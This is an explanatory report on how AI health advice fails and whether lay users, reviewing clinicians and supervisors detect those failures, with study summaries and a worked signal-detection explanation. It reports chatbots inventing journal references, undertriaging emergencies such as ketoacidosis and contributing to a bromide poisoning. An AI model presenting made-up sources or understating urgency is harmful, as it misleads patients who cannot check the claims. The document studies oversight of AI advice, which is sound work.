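# Can users and supervisors detect failures of AI health advice?

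## How AI health advice fails and who is meant to notice

AI health advice is any answer that a chatbot or similar program gives to a question about symptoms, treatment, medicines or diet. Some of it goes straight to the public, and some goes to clinicians, who use it in their own decisions or check it and pass it on to patients. Either way, somebody has to notice when an answer is wrong. This is usually called detection, and it is separate from correcting the answer or declining to act on it.

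Many people use AI for health advice, though the counts come from companies that sell the tools. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* repeats an OpenAI figure of around 40 million US adults a day using ChatGPT for health advice. That would be roughly one in seven American adults, which is high enough to suspect that OpenAI was counting users worldwide. Microsoft counts more than 50 million health sessions a day, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Pushes Toward 'Medical Superintelligence' in Healthcare*, but this can't be compared with OpenAI's figure because one person can open several sessions. Among American physicians, 66% use AI, according to an American Medical Association survey cited in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025).

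### The bromide case

A 60-year-old man in Seattle did not notice bad advice from ChatGPT. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk of the University of Washington, describes his illness. The man worried about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet. According to BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity*, he then spent three months eating sodium bromide instead, a former sedative now used mainly for purposes such as cleaning. He had bought it online. He came to the emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and he developed paranoia and hallucinations. The cause was bromism, a syndrome that results from long exposure to bromide.

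His doctors did not start with the explanation in hand. He told them at first that he took no medicines or supplements, and his blood test pointed the wrong way. El.kz's *Case of bromism influenced by use of AI* (2025) gives his chloride reading as 126 mmol/L, against a normal range of 98 to 108, in a man who had been trying to avoid chloride. (Many laboratory machines count bromide as chloride.)

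The case is weak evidence about what the chatbot said. The physicians never saw the conversation, so nobody can say what the man typed, whether he mentioned food, or whether he skipped a warning in the reply. When the physicians asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and said that context matters, but gave no specific health warning. This makes the man's account plausible but doesn't confirm it, because chatbots' replies vary. *His psychosis was a mystery—until doctors learned about ChatGPT's health advice* (Dolan, 2025) is suitably cautious in saying that AI "may have" influenced the psychosis. The case is better evidence about detection, because the man followed a dangerous plan for three months without recognizing the danger, and nobody else found out until he was admitted to hospital.

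### Why right and wrong answers look alike

ChatGPT and its rivals run on large language models. Given some text, such a model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is finished. *Artificial intelligence in medicine* (2026), a primer for doctors in the *Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine*, similarly describes the process as predicting the most probable sequence. The probabilities come from training on a vast amount of writing, followed by further training on what makes a good reply. No step in this process checks the finished sentence against the facts, so the model can state a dose ten times too high as fluently and calmly as the correct one.

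Chatbots get their tone and much of their error from their training text. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* (2026) points out that they draw on question-and-answer forums and social media, while the science available to them is mostly open-access work, which makes up only 30–50% of published studies. Some medical tools first search guidelines and journal articles and give the results to the model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This gives the model better material, but it still writes the answer word by word. How easily an answer reads is therefore a poor guide to whether it is true.

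### Four ways to be wrong

Health advice can fail by being false. Wu and colleagues describe a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wanted to continue treatment. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro called a cautious second attempt reasonable and laid out a plan with preventive drugs, a slower drip and vital sign checks every 15 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 advised stopping, because the guidance is to discontinue the drug after a reaction of that grade. A reader has to know that guidance to catch Gemini's error. The precautions don't reveal it, since a careful doctor would include the same ones if a second attempt were acceptable.

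An omission is harder to see, because every sentence in the answer may be correct. A sound plan for an ordinary urinary infection includes a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on which symptoms should bring the patient back. If an answer leaves out that advice, the rest is still accurate, and readers can notice the gap only if they already know what a complete answer contains. *IatroBench* (2026) scores harm from what a model states separately from harm by omission. GPT-5.2 scored 0.09 for harmful statements, on a scale that runs up to 3, but 1.13 for omissions. Anthropic's Opus scored 0.16 and 0.79. A test that scored only statements would have rated these two models the safest. Withholding information is sometimes right, though. For example, a model should not give an exact insulin dose to someone who hasn't provided their correction factor (how far one unit lowers their blood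 sugar).

AI health advice can also undertriage, which means advising less urgent care than the case needs. DHInsights (2026) describes a test case in which a patient had symptoms consistent with early respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, described the danger in its explanation but advised the patient to wait. An attentive person with no medical training could catch this error because the answer contradicts itself. When the explanation and the advice both understate the urgency, the reader needs to know how quickly the condition can become dangerous to notice the error.

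Invented references are the easiest of these failures to check, but perhaps the least often checked. A chatbot might support a claim about a stem-cell treatment by citing a journal article that doesn't exist. HealthDay's *AI health advice could do more harm than good, study warns* reports that some of the sources chatbots gave in one large audit were incomplete or made up. Anyone can search for an article's title without medical knowledge. Checking whether a real article supports the claim is harder, because someone has to read and understand it.

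### How often it happens

Published failure rates range from about 3% to more than 50%. Most of that spread arises because researchers asked different questions and defined failure differently.

The audit that found the invented references also found one of the highest rates of problematic answers. In *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026), published in *BMJ Open*, Tiller and colleagues put 50 questions each to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each field rated 49.6% of the replies problematic (30% somewhat and 19.6% highly), according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation-prone health topics* (2026). The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, and they refused only two of the 250 questions.

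One headline turned this into *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing*, which goes too far because "somewhat problematic" is a looser standard than "wrong". The 19.6% is the more useful number, but neither figure shows how often current models fail on ordinary questions. Tiller and colleagues wrote their prompts to push the models towards misinformation, in fields they picked because misinformation is common there, and they collected the answers in February 2025 from models that the companies have since replaced.

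In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested only how well ChatGPT Health, which launched in January 2026, judged urgency. They wrote 60 patient scenarios. Three physicians set the correct level of urgency for each one, using guidelines from 56 medical societies, according to TechBriefly's *ChatGPT Health fails to triage 52% of true emergencies* (2026). The researchers then ran every scenario under 16 conditions, varying factors such as the patient's race, gender and insurance, which produced 960 replies.

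ChatGPT Health undertriaged 52% of the emergencies. It recognised classic ones such as stroke and anaphylaxis, but it sent patients with diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) for evaluation within 24 to 48 hours instead of to an emergency department. It also overtriaged about 65% of non-urgent cases by sending them to a doctor. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) gives the error rates as 48% for emergencies and 35% for non-urgent cases. These are probably the shares that the system got right, since they equal 100% minus the error rates above.

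When the patient's account in a scenario played down the symptoms, the odds of a shift towards less urgent care were 11.7 times as high. Race and gender had no significant effect. Not every medical AI system errs towards delay. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined a tool built for physicians and found that its mistakes leaned towards caution.

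Wu and colleagues' test, NOHARM, is the most detailed of the three and the closest to doctors' work. Its cases are based on written questions that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists, who answer from the medical record without seeing the patient. The researchers chose 100 cases across ten specialties and altered details to hide the patients' identities. For each case they listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, 4,249 in all. Three physicians rated every action on a scale from 1 (severely harmful to do) to 9 (severely harmful to leave out). An error counted as severe only if it involved taking an action all three had rated 1 or leaving out one all three had rated 9.

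By this strict standard, individual AI systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases in the mid-2026 revision of the study. Medical tools that search the literature before answering had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Every model also did worse when the researchers changed details of a case that should have made no difference to the advice. For comparison, Wu and colleagues scored an imaginary adviser who recommended nothing, and its rate was 37%, higher than any model's.

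The omission figure needs careful interpretation. A language model did the grading. It agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but it often marked a step as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the missing items were counselling and follow-up, which a human doctor might also leave out of a reply to a colleague. Wu and colleagues say that their rates describe the chosen cases and do not measure how often patients come to harm.

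None of these studies gives the share of ordinary health questions that a current chatbot gets wrong, which is the figure the public would most like to have. The 52% is a share of emergencies only, and most health questions are not about emergencies.

### When the system beats the doctors

In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* that seems at first to suggest the opposite. Their system, MAI-DxO, has a language model act as a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, argue and choose the next test. It was tested on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues, 2025) explains the format. The doctor or AI system asks questions and orders tests, a second language model releases the findings piece by piece, and the doctor or system decides when to commit to a diagnosis. That diagnosis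 is compared with the one already established for the case.

According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), MAI-DxO was right in 83% of these cases, compared with 36% for physicians with textbooks and the internet. On cases from emergency room admissions, the scores were 80% and 47%. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the system's work-ups also cost less than the doctors'. Park Jeong-min (2026), writing for the Korean site iNews24, relays TechCrunch's objection that the physicians were generalists, while in a real hospital such cases would go to specialists or a team. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study was a simulation and did not establish what happens to patients. The next step is a trial at Beth Israel Deaconess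 Medical Center in Boston.

The result is more consistent with the failure rates than it seems, because a system can be excellent at naming a disease and still leave necessary steps out of a treatment plan. The gap between 83% and 36% is a problem for anyone relying on human checking. The system was still wrong in about one hard case in six, but a generalist who overruled it at every disagreement would score 36%, the same as without it.

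### Who is in a position to notice

The only person checking a consumer chatbot's health advice is usually the lay user, someone without medical training who asks for or reads the advice. OpenAI's terms make this user responsible for checking it. Under the terms quoted in Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, users are not to treat the output as a sole source or use it for diagnosis or treatment. For OpenAI's hospital product, the responsibility moves to the professional, who should "always verify" the information, as quoted in Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*.

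That professional may be a reviewer, meaning a clinician who checks an AI draft or recommendation before anyone uses it. Or they may be a supervisor, who is responsible for whole conversations between an AI system and patients and who watches them live, approves them afterwards or reads a sample. What each person can see varies from one service to another, but the usual pattern is this:

| | The patient | The medical record | The conversation | The answer |
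|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay user | Yes, often their own body | Sometimes, in part | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer | Sometimes | Usually | Often not | Yes |
| Supervisor | Rarely | Depends on the service | Yes, if they open it | Yes, if they open it |

Lay users have facts that nobody else has. The man in Seattle was the only person who knew what he was putting on his food, but he did not know that bromide is toxic. Experiments with lay users test how often such gaps in knowledge matter.

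A reviewer has the medical knowledge but may not use all the help available. As part of NOHARM, Wu and colleagues had 101 generalist physicians write plans for six cases each, some with GPT-5.4 in a chat window. Doctors with AI help did better than those without, but worse than leading models alone. They sent the chatbot an average of 1.8 messages per case where they used it, and left many of its sound suggestions out of their plans. If they had adopted every suggestion it made, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and the chatbot's own. The study measured the quality of the plans. Unlike experiments on the review of drafts, it did not test whether doctors catch planted mistakes. But its results suggest that a clinician who has an answer on the screen may not have weighed all of it.

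Supervisors have too many AI recommendations to check one by one, so Wu and colleagues expect health systems to move clinicians from reviewing every output to overseeing and auditing. Auditing a sample leaves most answers unread by any clinician. Live monitoring helps only if the person watching can step in before the patient acts.

Even a supervisor who reads a conversation sees only what the patient typed. If a patient with ketoacidosis plays down the symptoms, the supervisor has the same misleading account that the model had. Similarly, if the man who asked what can replace chloride never mentioned food, a clinician reviewing the exchange would have had to think to ask him what the replacement was for.

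## Testing whether people detect errors

To test whether people can detect errors, researchers give them a mixture of right and wrong answers and record which ones they flag. In a poorly designed test, someone who is suspicious of every answer can appear skilled. Regulators face the same problem when they test human oversight, a core requirement of the EU's AI Act. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that checklists are simple but may be ineffective, while experiments take far more resources.

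### Running the test

The first step is to collect answers, ideally from the system people will be using, in reply to questions that real patients or doctors have asked. This may yield too few wrong answers, so many researchers add seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real or realistic answers. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin asked commercial chatbots for incorrect but plausible replies to quiz questions. But in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), who are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, found that their model refused to state falsehoods and sometimes explained why, which revealed that it had been told to give a wrong answer. They now use code to insert the errors after the model has replied.

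Before the test starts, experts should then decide independently which answers are wrong and record what each error is and where it occurs. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) had an AI tool generate 15 short health conversations and decided for themselves that five were inaccurate, without asking a clinician. If they mislabelled a conversation, a participant who judged it correctly would have counted as mistaken.

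The next step is to mix right and wrong answers that differ only in correctness. If every wrong answer concerned chest pain and every right one concerned heartburn, the test might only measure how nervous people are about chest pain. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) avoided this problem by preparing both a right and a wrong answer to each of six general-knowledge questions. Each of their 199 participants saw three right and three wrong answers, assigned to the questions at random.

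*Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) uses pairs of clinical notes that differ by a single sentence. A checker gets credit for a pair only if it flags the incorrect note and passes the correct one. Random guessing succeeds on 25% of pairs. Flagging every note succeeds on none, although on a set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect notes it would get two-thirds of the maximum F1, a common score that combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are justified. The checkers in this study were language models, but the scoring would work just as well for people.

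Participants should not know which answers are wrong or how many there are, and each participant should see the answers in a different order. Denecke and Gabarron showed all participants the same order, so they can't rule out that participants became warier or more tired as they went along.

Finally, researchers should record separately what people flag, what they correct and what they act on. Someone might find a suggested salt substitute odd, have no idea what would be safer, and buy it anyway. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, similarly distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Nearly every study they reviewed measured reliance, but few measured doubt or checking directly. It is also better to observe whether people check an answer than to ask them. Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension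 to log the pages participants visited, because earlier research had depended on people's own reports of whether they looked anything up.

A reader can also flag a flawed answer for the wrong reason. In the melanoma case described earlier, a reader might object to Gemini's plan because checking vital signs every 15 minutes seems excessive, without noticing that the patient shouldn't have been given the drug again. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) therefore counts "right-reason hits", where the checker names the actual error. This is why the experts need to write down where each error is.

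### Trust, satisfaction and guesses about authorship

Many studies ask participants how much they trusted the chatbot. A trust rating is usually a single judgement of the whole system, whereas detecting errors requires telling its right answers from its wrong ones, so trust ratings don't always reflect how well people detect errors. Pak and colleagues found that one group of students was slightly better than another at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who got no feedback were harder to persuade of false claims than of true ones, yet afterwards they trusted the assistant that had made the false claims just as much as other participants trusted a helpful one.

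In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence don't necessarily show whether people rely on the right answers. Satisfaction is no better an indicator. In an experiment cited by Blanchard and colleagues, people shopping for cars enjoyed using a language model more than a traditional search engine, even when their decisions were less accurate.

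Recognizing that a machine wrote a text is different from detecting errors in it. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of replies to questions about medicines, three levels of evaluator recognized 209 of 210 chatbot replies as AI-written, probably helped by the fact that these replies were typically more than twice as long as the physicians'. The researchers needed two other investigators to screen the replies for factual errors. Recognition was less accurate in a study described in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, where health professionals identified 73% of GPT's messages and only 50% of those by real doctors. Neither result shows how many wrong doses or missing warnings the readers would have caught.

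### Separating skill from suspicion

A checker who flags 80% of the wrong answers may be good at telling wrong answers from right ones, or may flag most answers. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations.

In 1949, the president of the Radiological Society of North America noted that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Researchers later used signal detection theory to show that part of the difference lay in how readily each radiologist called an image abnormal (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999, *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*). *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes applying the same theory to people who oversee AI.

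The theory assumes that every answer raises some amount of doubt in the checker's mind. Wrong answers raise more doubt on average, but the amounts vary and the two groups overlap. The checker flags an answer when the doubt passes a certain level, called the threshold. Two rates describe the results:

- The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong answers that the checker flags.
- The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of right answers that the checker flags.

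Two more numbers follow from these:

- Discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Threshold: c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

The function z converts a share into the point on the bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. The point is measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0 because half the area lies to the left of the middle, z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1.

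In these terms, d′ is the distance between the average doubt that wrong answers raise and the average doubt that right answers raise. A d′ of 0 means the checker can't tell wrong answers from right ones. The value of c shows where the threshold lies relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A positive c means the checker is reluctant to flag answers, and a negative c means they flag readily.

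### Two checkers with the same skill

Suppose that 20 of 100 answers are wrong, and two people check all of them.

| | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged (of 20) | 12 | 16 |
| Right answers flagged (of 80) | 16 | 32 |
| Hit rate, H | 60% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate, F | 20% | 40% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Threshold, c | 0.29 | −0.29 |
| Answers judged correctly | 76 | 64 |

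For A, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(20%) is −0.84. Their difference, d′, is about 1.10, and c, which is half their sum with the sign reversed, is about 0.29. For B, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(40%) is −0.25, which gives the same d′ and a c of about −0.29. B is more suspicious than A but no better at telling wrong answers from right ones.

Simpler scores would mislead here. B has the higher hit rate, but A judges more answers correctly. Someone who flagged nothing would beat both on the second measure, with 80 correct judgements out of 100. Scoring only hits has the opposite problem, as Peh and colleagues point out, because it rewards suspicion. They therefore place true but surprising statements beside the errors and mark people down for changing them.

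Now suppose that A sees a banner saying that AI can make mistakes, and becomes warier of everything. A might then behave exactly like B. A study that reported only hit rates would announce that the warning had raised detection from 60% to 80%, but A would also be rejecting twice as many right answers, and d′ would not have moved. Something similar happens in court. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research showing that the way judges define reasonable doubt changes how willing jurors are to convict, but not how well they distinguish the guilty from the innocent. (Real warnings may not achieve even this much. Blanchard and colleagues found their effects weak and mixed.)

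If A had learned to recognize errors better, A might have flagged 80% of the wrong answers and still only 20% of the right ones. That would raise d′ to about 1.68. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), a study of real and AI-generated images, training raised d′ by 0.36 with no significant change in c.

Greater suspicion can still be worthwhile. B misses four fewer errors than A but raises 16 more false alarms, so B is the better checker if a miss does more than four times as much harm as a false alarm. That is easily true when a miss means someone stays at home with ketoacidosis and a false alarm means an unnecessary call to a nurse. It may not be true for a doctor who has to rewrite every draft they flag. The best threshold also depends on how common errors are.

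### Getting the numbers right

A test with few wrong answers gives imprecise results. If a checker catches 12 of 20 errors, their true hit rate could plausibly be from about 39% to 78%, so a score of 16 on a second such test would not be good evidence that it had changed. Small tests also produce many rates of exactly 0% or 100%, for which z is infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of answers before calculating each rate. Someone who flags all five wrong answers then has a hit rate of 5.5/6, or 92%.

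The formula for d′ also assumes that doubt follows a bell curve with the same spread for both kinds of answer. If that assumption is wrong, d′ can change when only the threshold has moved. Confidence ratings can reveal this problem, unlike yes-or-no flags, because each level of confidence acts as a separate threshold.

When people rate answers on a scale, researchers have to decide which ratings count as flagging an error. Denecke and Gabarron asked people how far they agreed that each answer was accurate. If only disagreement counts as a flag, the rates calculated from their published figures are about 58% for hits and 14% for false alarms. If neutral replies count too, the rates become 77% and 25%. People's measured ability to tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones barely changes (d′ goes from about 1.3 to 1.4), but a reader who saw only the hit rate would get a quite different impression.

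The definition of a "hit" also varies between studies. In Pak and colleagues' work and in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit is accepting a right answer and a false alarm is accepting a wrong one. This leaves d′ the same but reverses the sign of c, so a positive c in those studies means that the person accepts answers too rarely.

### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance means accepting wrong AI answers, and underreliance means rejecting right ones. The simplest measures are the share of wrong answers that people accept and the share of right answers that they reject. If people act on everything they don't flag, overreliance is 100% minus the hit rate, and underreliance equals the false-alarm rate. Checker A would have 40% overreliance and 20% underreliance, and B would have the reverse.

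Reporting only overreliance or only underreliance gives an incomplete result. A person who rejects all AI advice has no overreliance, but in health that person would also ignore correct advice to go to an emergency department. Raees and Papangelis found that 13 of their 22 studies measured overreliance and only eight measured underreliance. Three other common measures don't separate the two, because they can be high either when the AI is good or when people follow it blindly. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction, which is how often people's decisions match the AI's, and the switch fraction, which is how often people who first disagree with the AI change their decision to match it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes weight of advice, which is how far people shift towards the AI's answer on a continuous scale.

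The simple calculation has a weakness too. When someone accepts a wrong answer, it doesn't show whether the AI misled them or they would have made the same mistake alone. Most researchers therefore ask for an answer first, then show the AI's advice and allow a change. Suppose that a person does this for 100 yes-or-no questions and the AI is right on 80 of them:

| Person's first answer | AI's answer | Questions | Final answer right |
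|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 30 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

Overreliance by the simple method is 80%, because the person ended up with the wrong answer on 16 of the 20 questions that the AI got wrong. But on 10 of those 16, they had been wrong from the start. The newer measures look only at questions where the person and the AI disagreed. Relative AI reliance is how often someone who started out wrong switched to the AI's right answer, here 30 of 40 times, or 75%. Relative self-reliance is how often someone who started out right kept their answer against wrong advice, here 4 of 10 times, or 40%. This person makes good use of right advice but often gives up right answers when the advice is wrong.

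These measures suit a diagnosis better than a conversation. People often ask a chatbot because they have no answer yet, and requiring them to commit to one first may make them think harder than they would at home. They may also follow only part of the advice, such as drinking fluids but not seeing a doctor, so researchers have to decide in advance which part to score.

### When the experts disagree

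All these calculations depend on knowing which answers are wrong, and doctors often disagree about that. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) studied 60,896 judgements in HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations that physicians graded against written criteria, and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), pairs of physicians agreed about 84% of the time on whether an answer was correct. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so researchers also report kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.61 in the German study and was 0.51 for two physicians who graded 911 items for *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench.

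Mistakes in the answer key make good checkers look worse. If the experts in the test of 100 answers wrongly marked four good answers as bad and four bad answers as good, a checker who judged every answer correctly would score a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

Dropping every answer that the experts disagree about would probably make the test too easy. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians agreed about clearly good or bad answers and split on borderline ones. This is partly a result of their method, since the researchers used the same votes to judge quality, but the pattern remained when they left out the case in question. It would be better to have the experts discuss disputed answers and agree on a verdict, as *JHealthBench-L* did, and then to report results with and without those answers.

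The odds that experts disagreed were also about 2.5 times as high when the question was ambiguous or lacked context, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Giving experts the patient's age, medicines and history should therefore reduce disagreement a little, though Borgohain and Mariathas attribute only about 3% of the variation to missing context or ambiguity.

Automated scoring cannot yet replace the experts. In a test described in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), researchers inserted errors into medical answers and scored the original and altered versions against written criteria. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, generic criteria scored 0.51 at ranking the original above a version with a wrong dose. Criteria that covered the relevant point scored 0.62.

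### Artificial errors and artificial patients

Errors planted by researchers may be easier or harder to spot than those a chatbot makes itself. One wrong answer in Pak and colleagues' quiz credited Hearst Castle to an unknown Italian immigrant who worked on it in secret and died penniless. Some students may have suspected this answer because it was melodramatic, even if they didn't know who the architect was. Real errors in health advice can look much more ordinary.

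Natural errors are often omissions, like most of the severe errors in the NOHARM study. The public sets of paired clinical notes that Zhang and Beheshti used contain only errors in which one statement replaces another. A checker could do well on these and still miss an answer that fails to say when to seek help. Peh and colleagues seed both omissions and unsupported additions, which is closer to how natural errors occur. Where possible, a test should include some natural errors and report them separately, so that readers can see whether the seeded ones were typical.

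The participants in these studies usually aren't ill. Denecke and Gabarron asked people what they would do in imaginary situations, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or online crowd workers, often on tasks that had nothing to do with their own lives. People with nothing at stake may accept answers they would otherwise question. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants relied on AI less and overrode it more when researchers paid them for accuracy. But being paid is not much like being ill. A sick person has more reason to check an answer, but may also be frightened, in pain or hoping to hear that nothing is wrong, so it is hard to say whether sick people would detect more errors or fewer.

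Participants who expect errors are a more predictable problem. Blanchard and colleagues note that people normally use a chatbot to get something done and seldom stop to judge whether each statement is true. Participants who are asked "Is this accurate?" 15 times in a row have to stop and judge every time. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who had heard that the AI made errors later reported noticing some, compared with 81.6% of those who hadn't. Pak and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by telling students that the study was about how usable a chatbot was. But after every question they also showed the students whether they had answered correctly, so most would soon have worked out that the chatbot was unreliable.

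Finally, a test needs a comparison group that works without AI but with the other resources people would normally use, such as a search engine or a textbook. Otherwise it can't show whether the AI left people better or worse off. The study that paid people for accuracy included a group without AI. When there was no such payment, people with AI advice answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right, so the advice must have led some of them to miss questions they would otherwise have answered correctly.

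It also helps to know how well the AI would do alone. In Pak and colleagues' quiz, students without the chatbot got 39% of the questions right, and students with it got 68% or 69%. The chatbot itself got 70% right, so a student who copied every answer without reading it would have done just as well.

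## Judging an answer without medical training

People without medical training reject wrong health answers more often than right ones, but the difference is large in some experiments and almost absent in others. Much depends on the type of error. Most readers object to an answer that dismisses a symptom outright, but more than half may let the error pass if the answer offers a likely and harmless cause. In full conversations with a chatbot, people also often leave out symptoms that it needs for a correct answer, and being more suspicious of its answers would not solve that problem.

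### Rating answers to other people's questions

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested 300 people on answers to real patients' questions. *NEJM AI* published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a site where physicians answer questions from the public, and had OpenAI's GPT-3 answer each one. Four physicians judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. Based on their votes, 56% of the answers were classed as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy. Each participant read ten questions with one answer apiece, picked at random from 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy ones.

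In one of the three experiments, 96 participants who did not know where the answers came from said whether each was valid and rated it from 1 to 5 in several other ways:

| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfying | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

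If "not valid" counts as a flag, these readers had a hit rate of 13% and a false-alarm rate of 5% on the AI answers, which gives a d′ of about 0.5 and a c of about 1.4. They could tell worse AI answers from better ones slightly, but they were so reluctant to call any answer invalid that this ability would hardly have protected them. Their willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly between the three kinds of answer.

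Another 98 participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI system had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and about as confident when wrong as when right. People who distrust AI therefore can't use that distrust to judge an unlabeled answer.

The grading probably understates how well these readers judged the answers. An answer was classed as low-accuracy if one physician voted yes and the other three voted maybe, even though none of them had called it wrong. The physicians also knew they were grading AI answers. Shekar and colleagues had three of them grade the doctors' answers too, and these three rated the AI answers as significantly less accurate. Six other physicians who didn't know the source found no significant difference. Some of the low-accuracy answers may therefore have been acceptable, and participants who called those answers valid would have been right.

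GPT-3 is obsolete, and the 44% figure doesn't apply to the chatbots people use now. The finding about readers is more likely to last, because it depends on whether they can judge a medical claim, not on how often a model makes a false one. Shekar and colleagues argue that it should apply to newer models because they can still produce inaccurate answers. A model that writes better also seems unlikely to make mistakes that are easier to spot. Longer replies could help readers, though, because they have more room for contradictions than GPT-3's answers, which averaged just over 40 words.

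A small study by Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, provides some evidence from newer models. They had three models each briefly answer 30 posts from AskDocs, a Reddit forum for medical questions. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them.

| Average rating | GPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
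|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Lay people: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Lay people: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The physicians saw clear differences between the three models, but the lay people trusted them all about equally. The lay people also found Gemini's answers the easiest to understand, although the physicians considered them the least complete.

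Comparing the answers within each model is more informative, since it shows whether lay people trusted its better answers more. The correlations between lay trust and the physicians' ratings of completeness were −0.02 for Claude, 0.08 for GPT-5 and 0.22 for Gemini, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. None of these was significant. Trust correlated with accuracy only for Gemini (0.47), and with logical consistency for both GPT-5 (0.50) and Gemini (0.45). Lay people may therefore notice when an answer is logically inconsistent, but there is little sign that they notice omissions, which made up most of the severe errors in the NOHARM study.

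These correlations are noisy. The raters within each group agreed only moderately, which made their average ratings so unreliable that the correlation could hardly go much above 0.5 even if physicians and lay people were judging exactly the same quality. Gemini's 0.47 is close to that limit. The researchers also calculated 45 such correlations, so one or two could look significant by chance. The lay group was small and young, with ten people whose average age was about 25.

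### What gets lost in a conversation

Outside experiments, people usually describe their own problem, read the reply and write back, rather than receive a finished answer to somebody else's question. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues followed 1,298 adults in the UK through this whole process.

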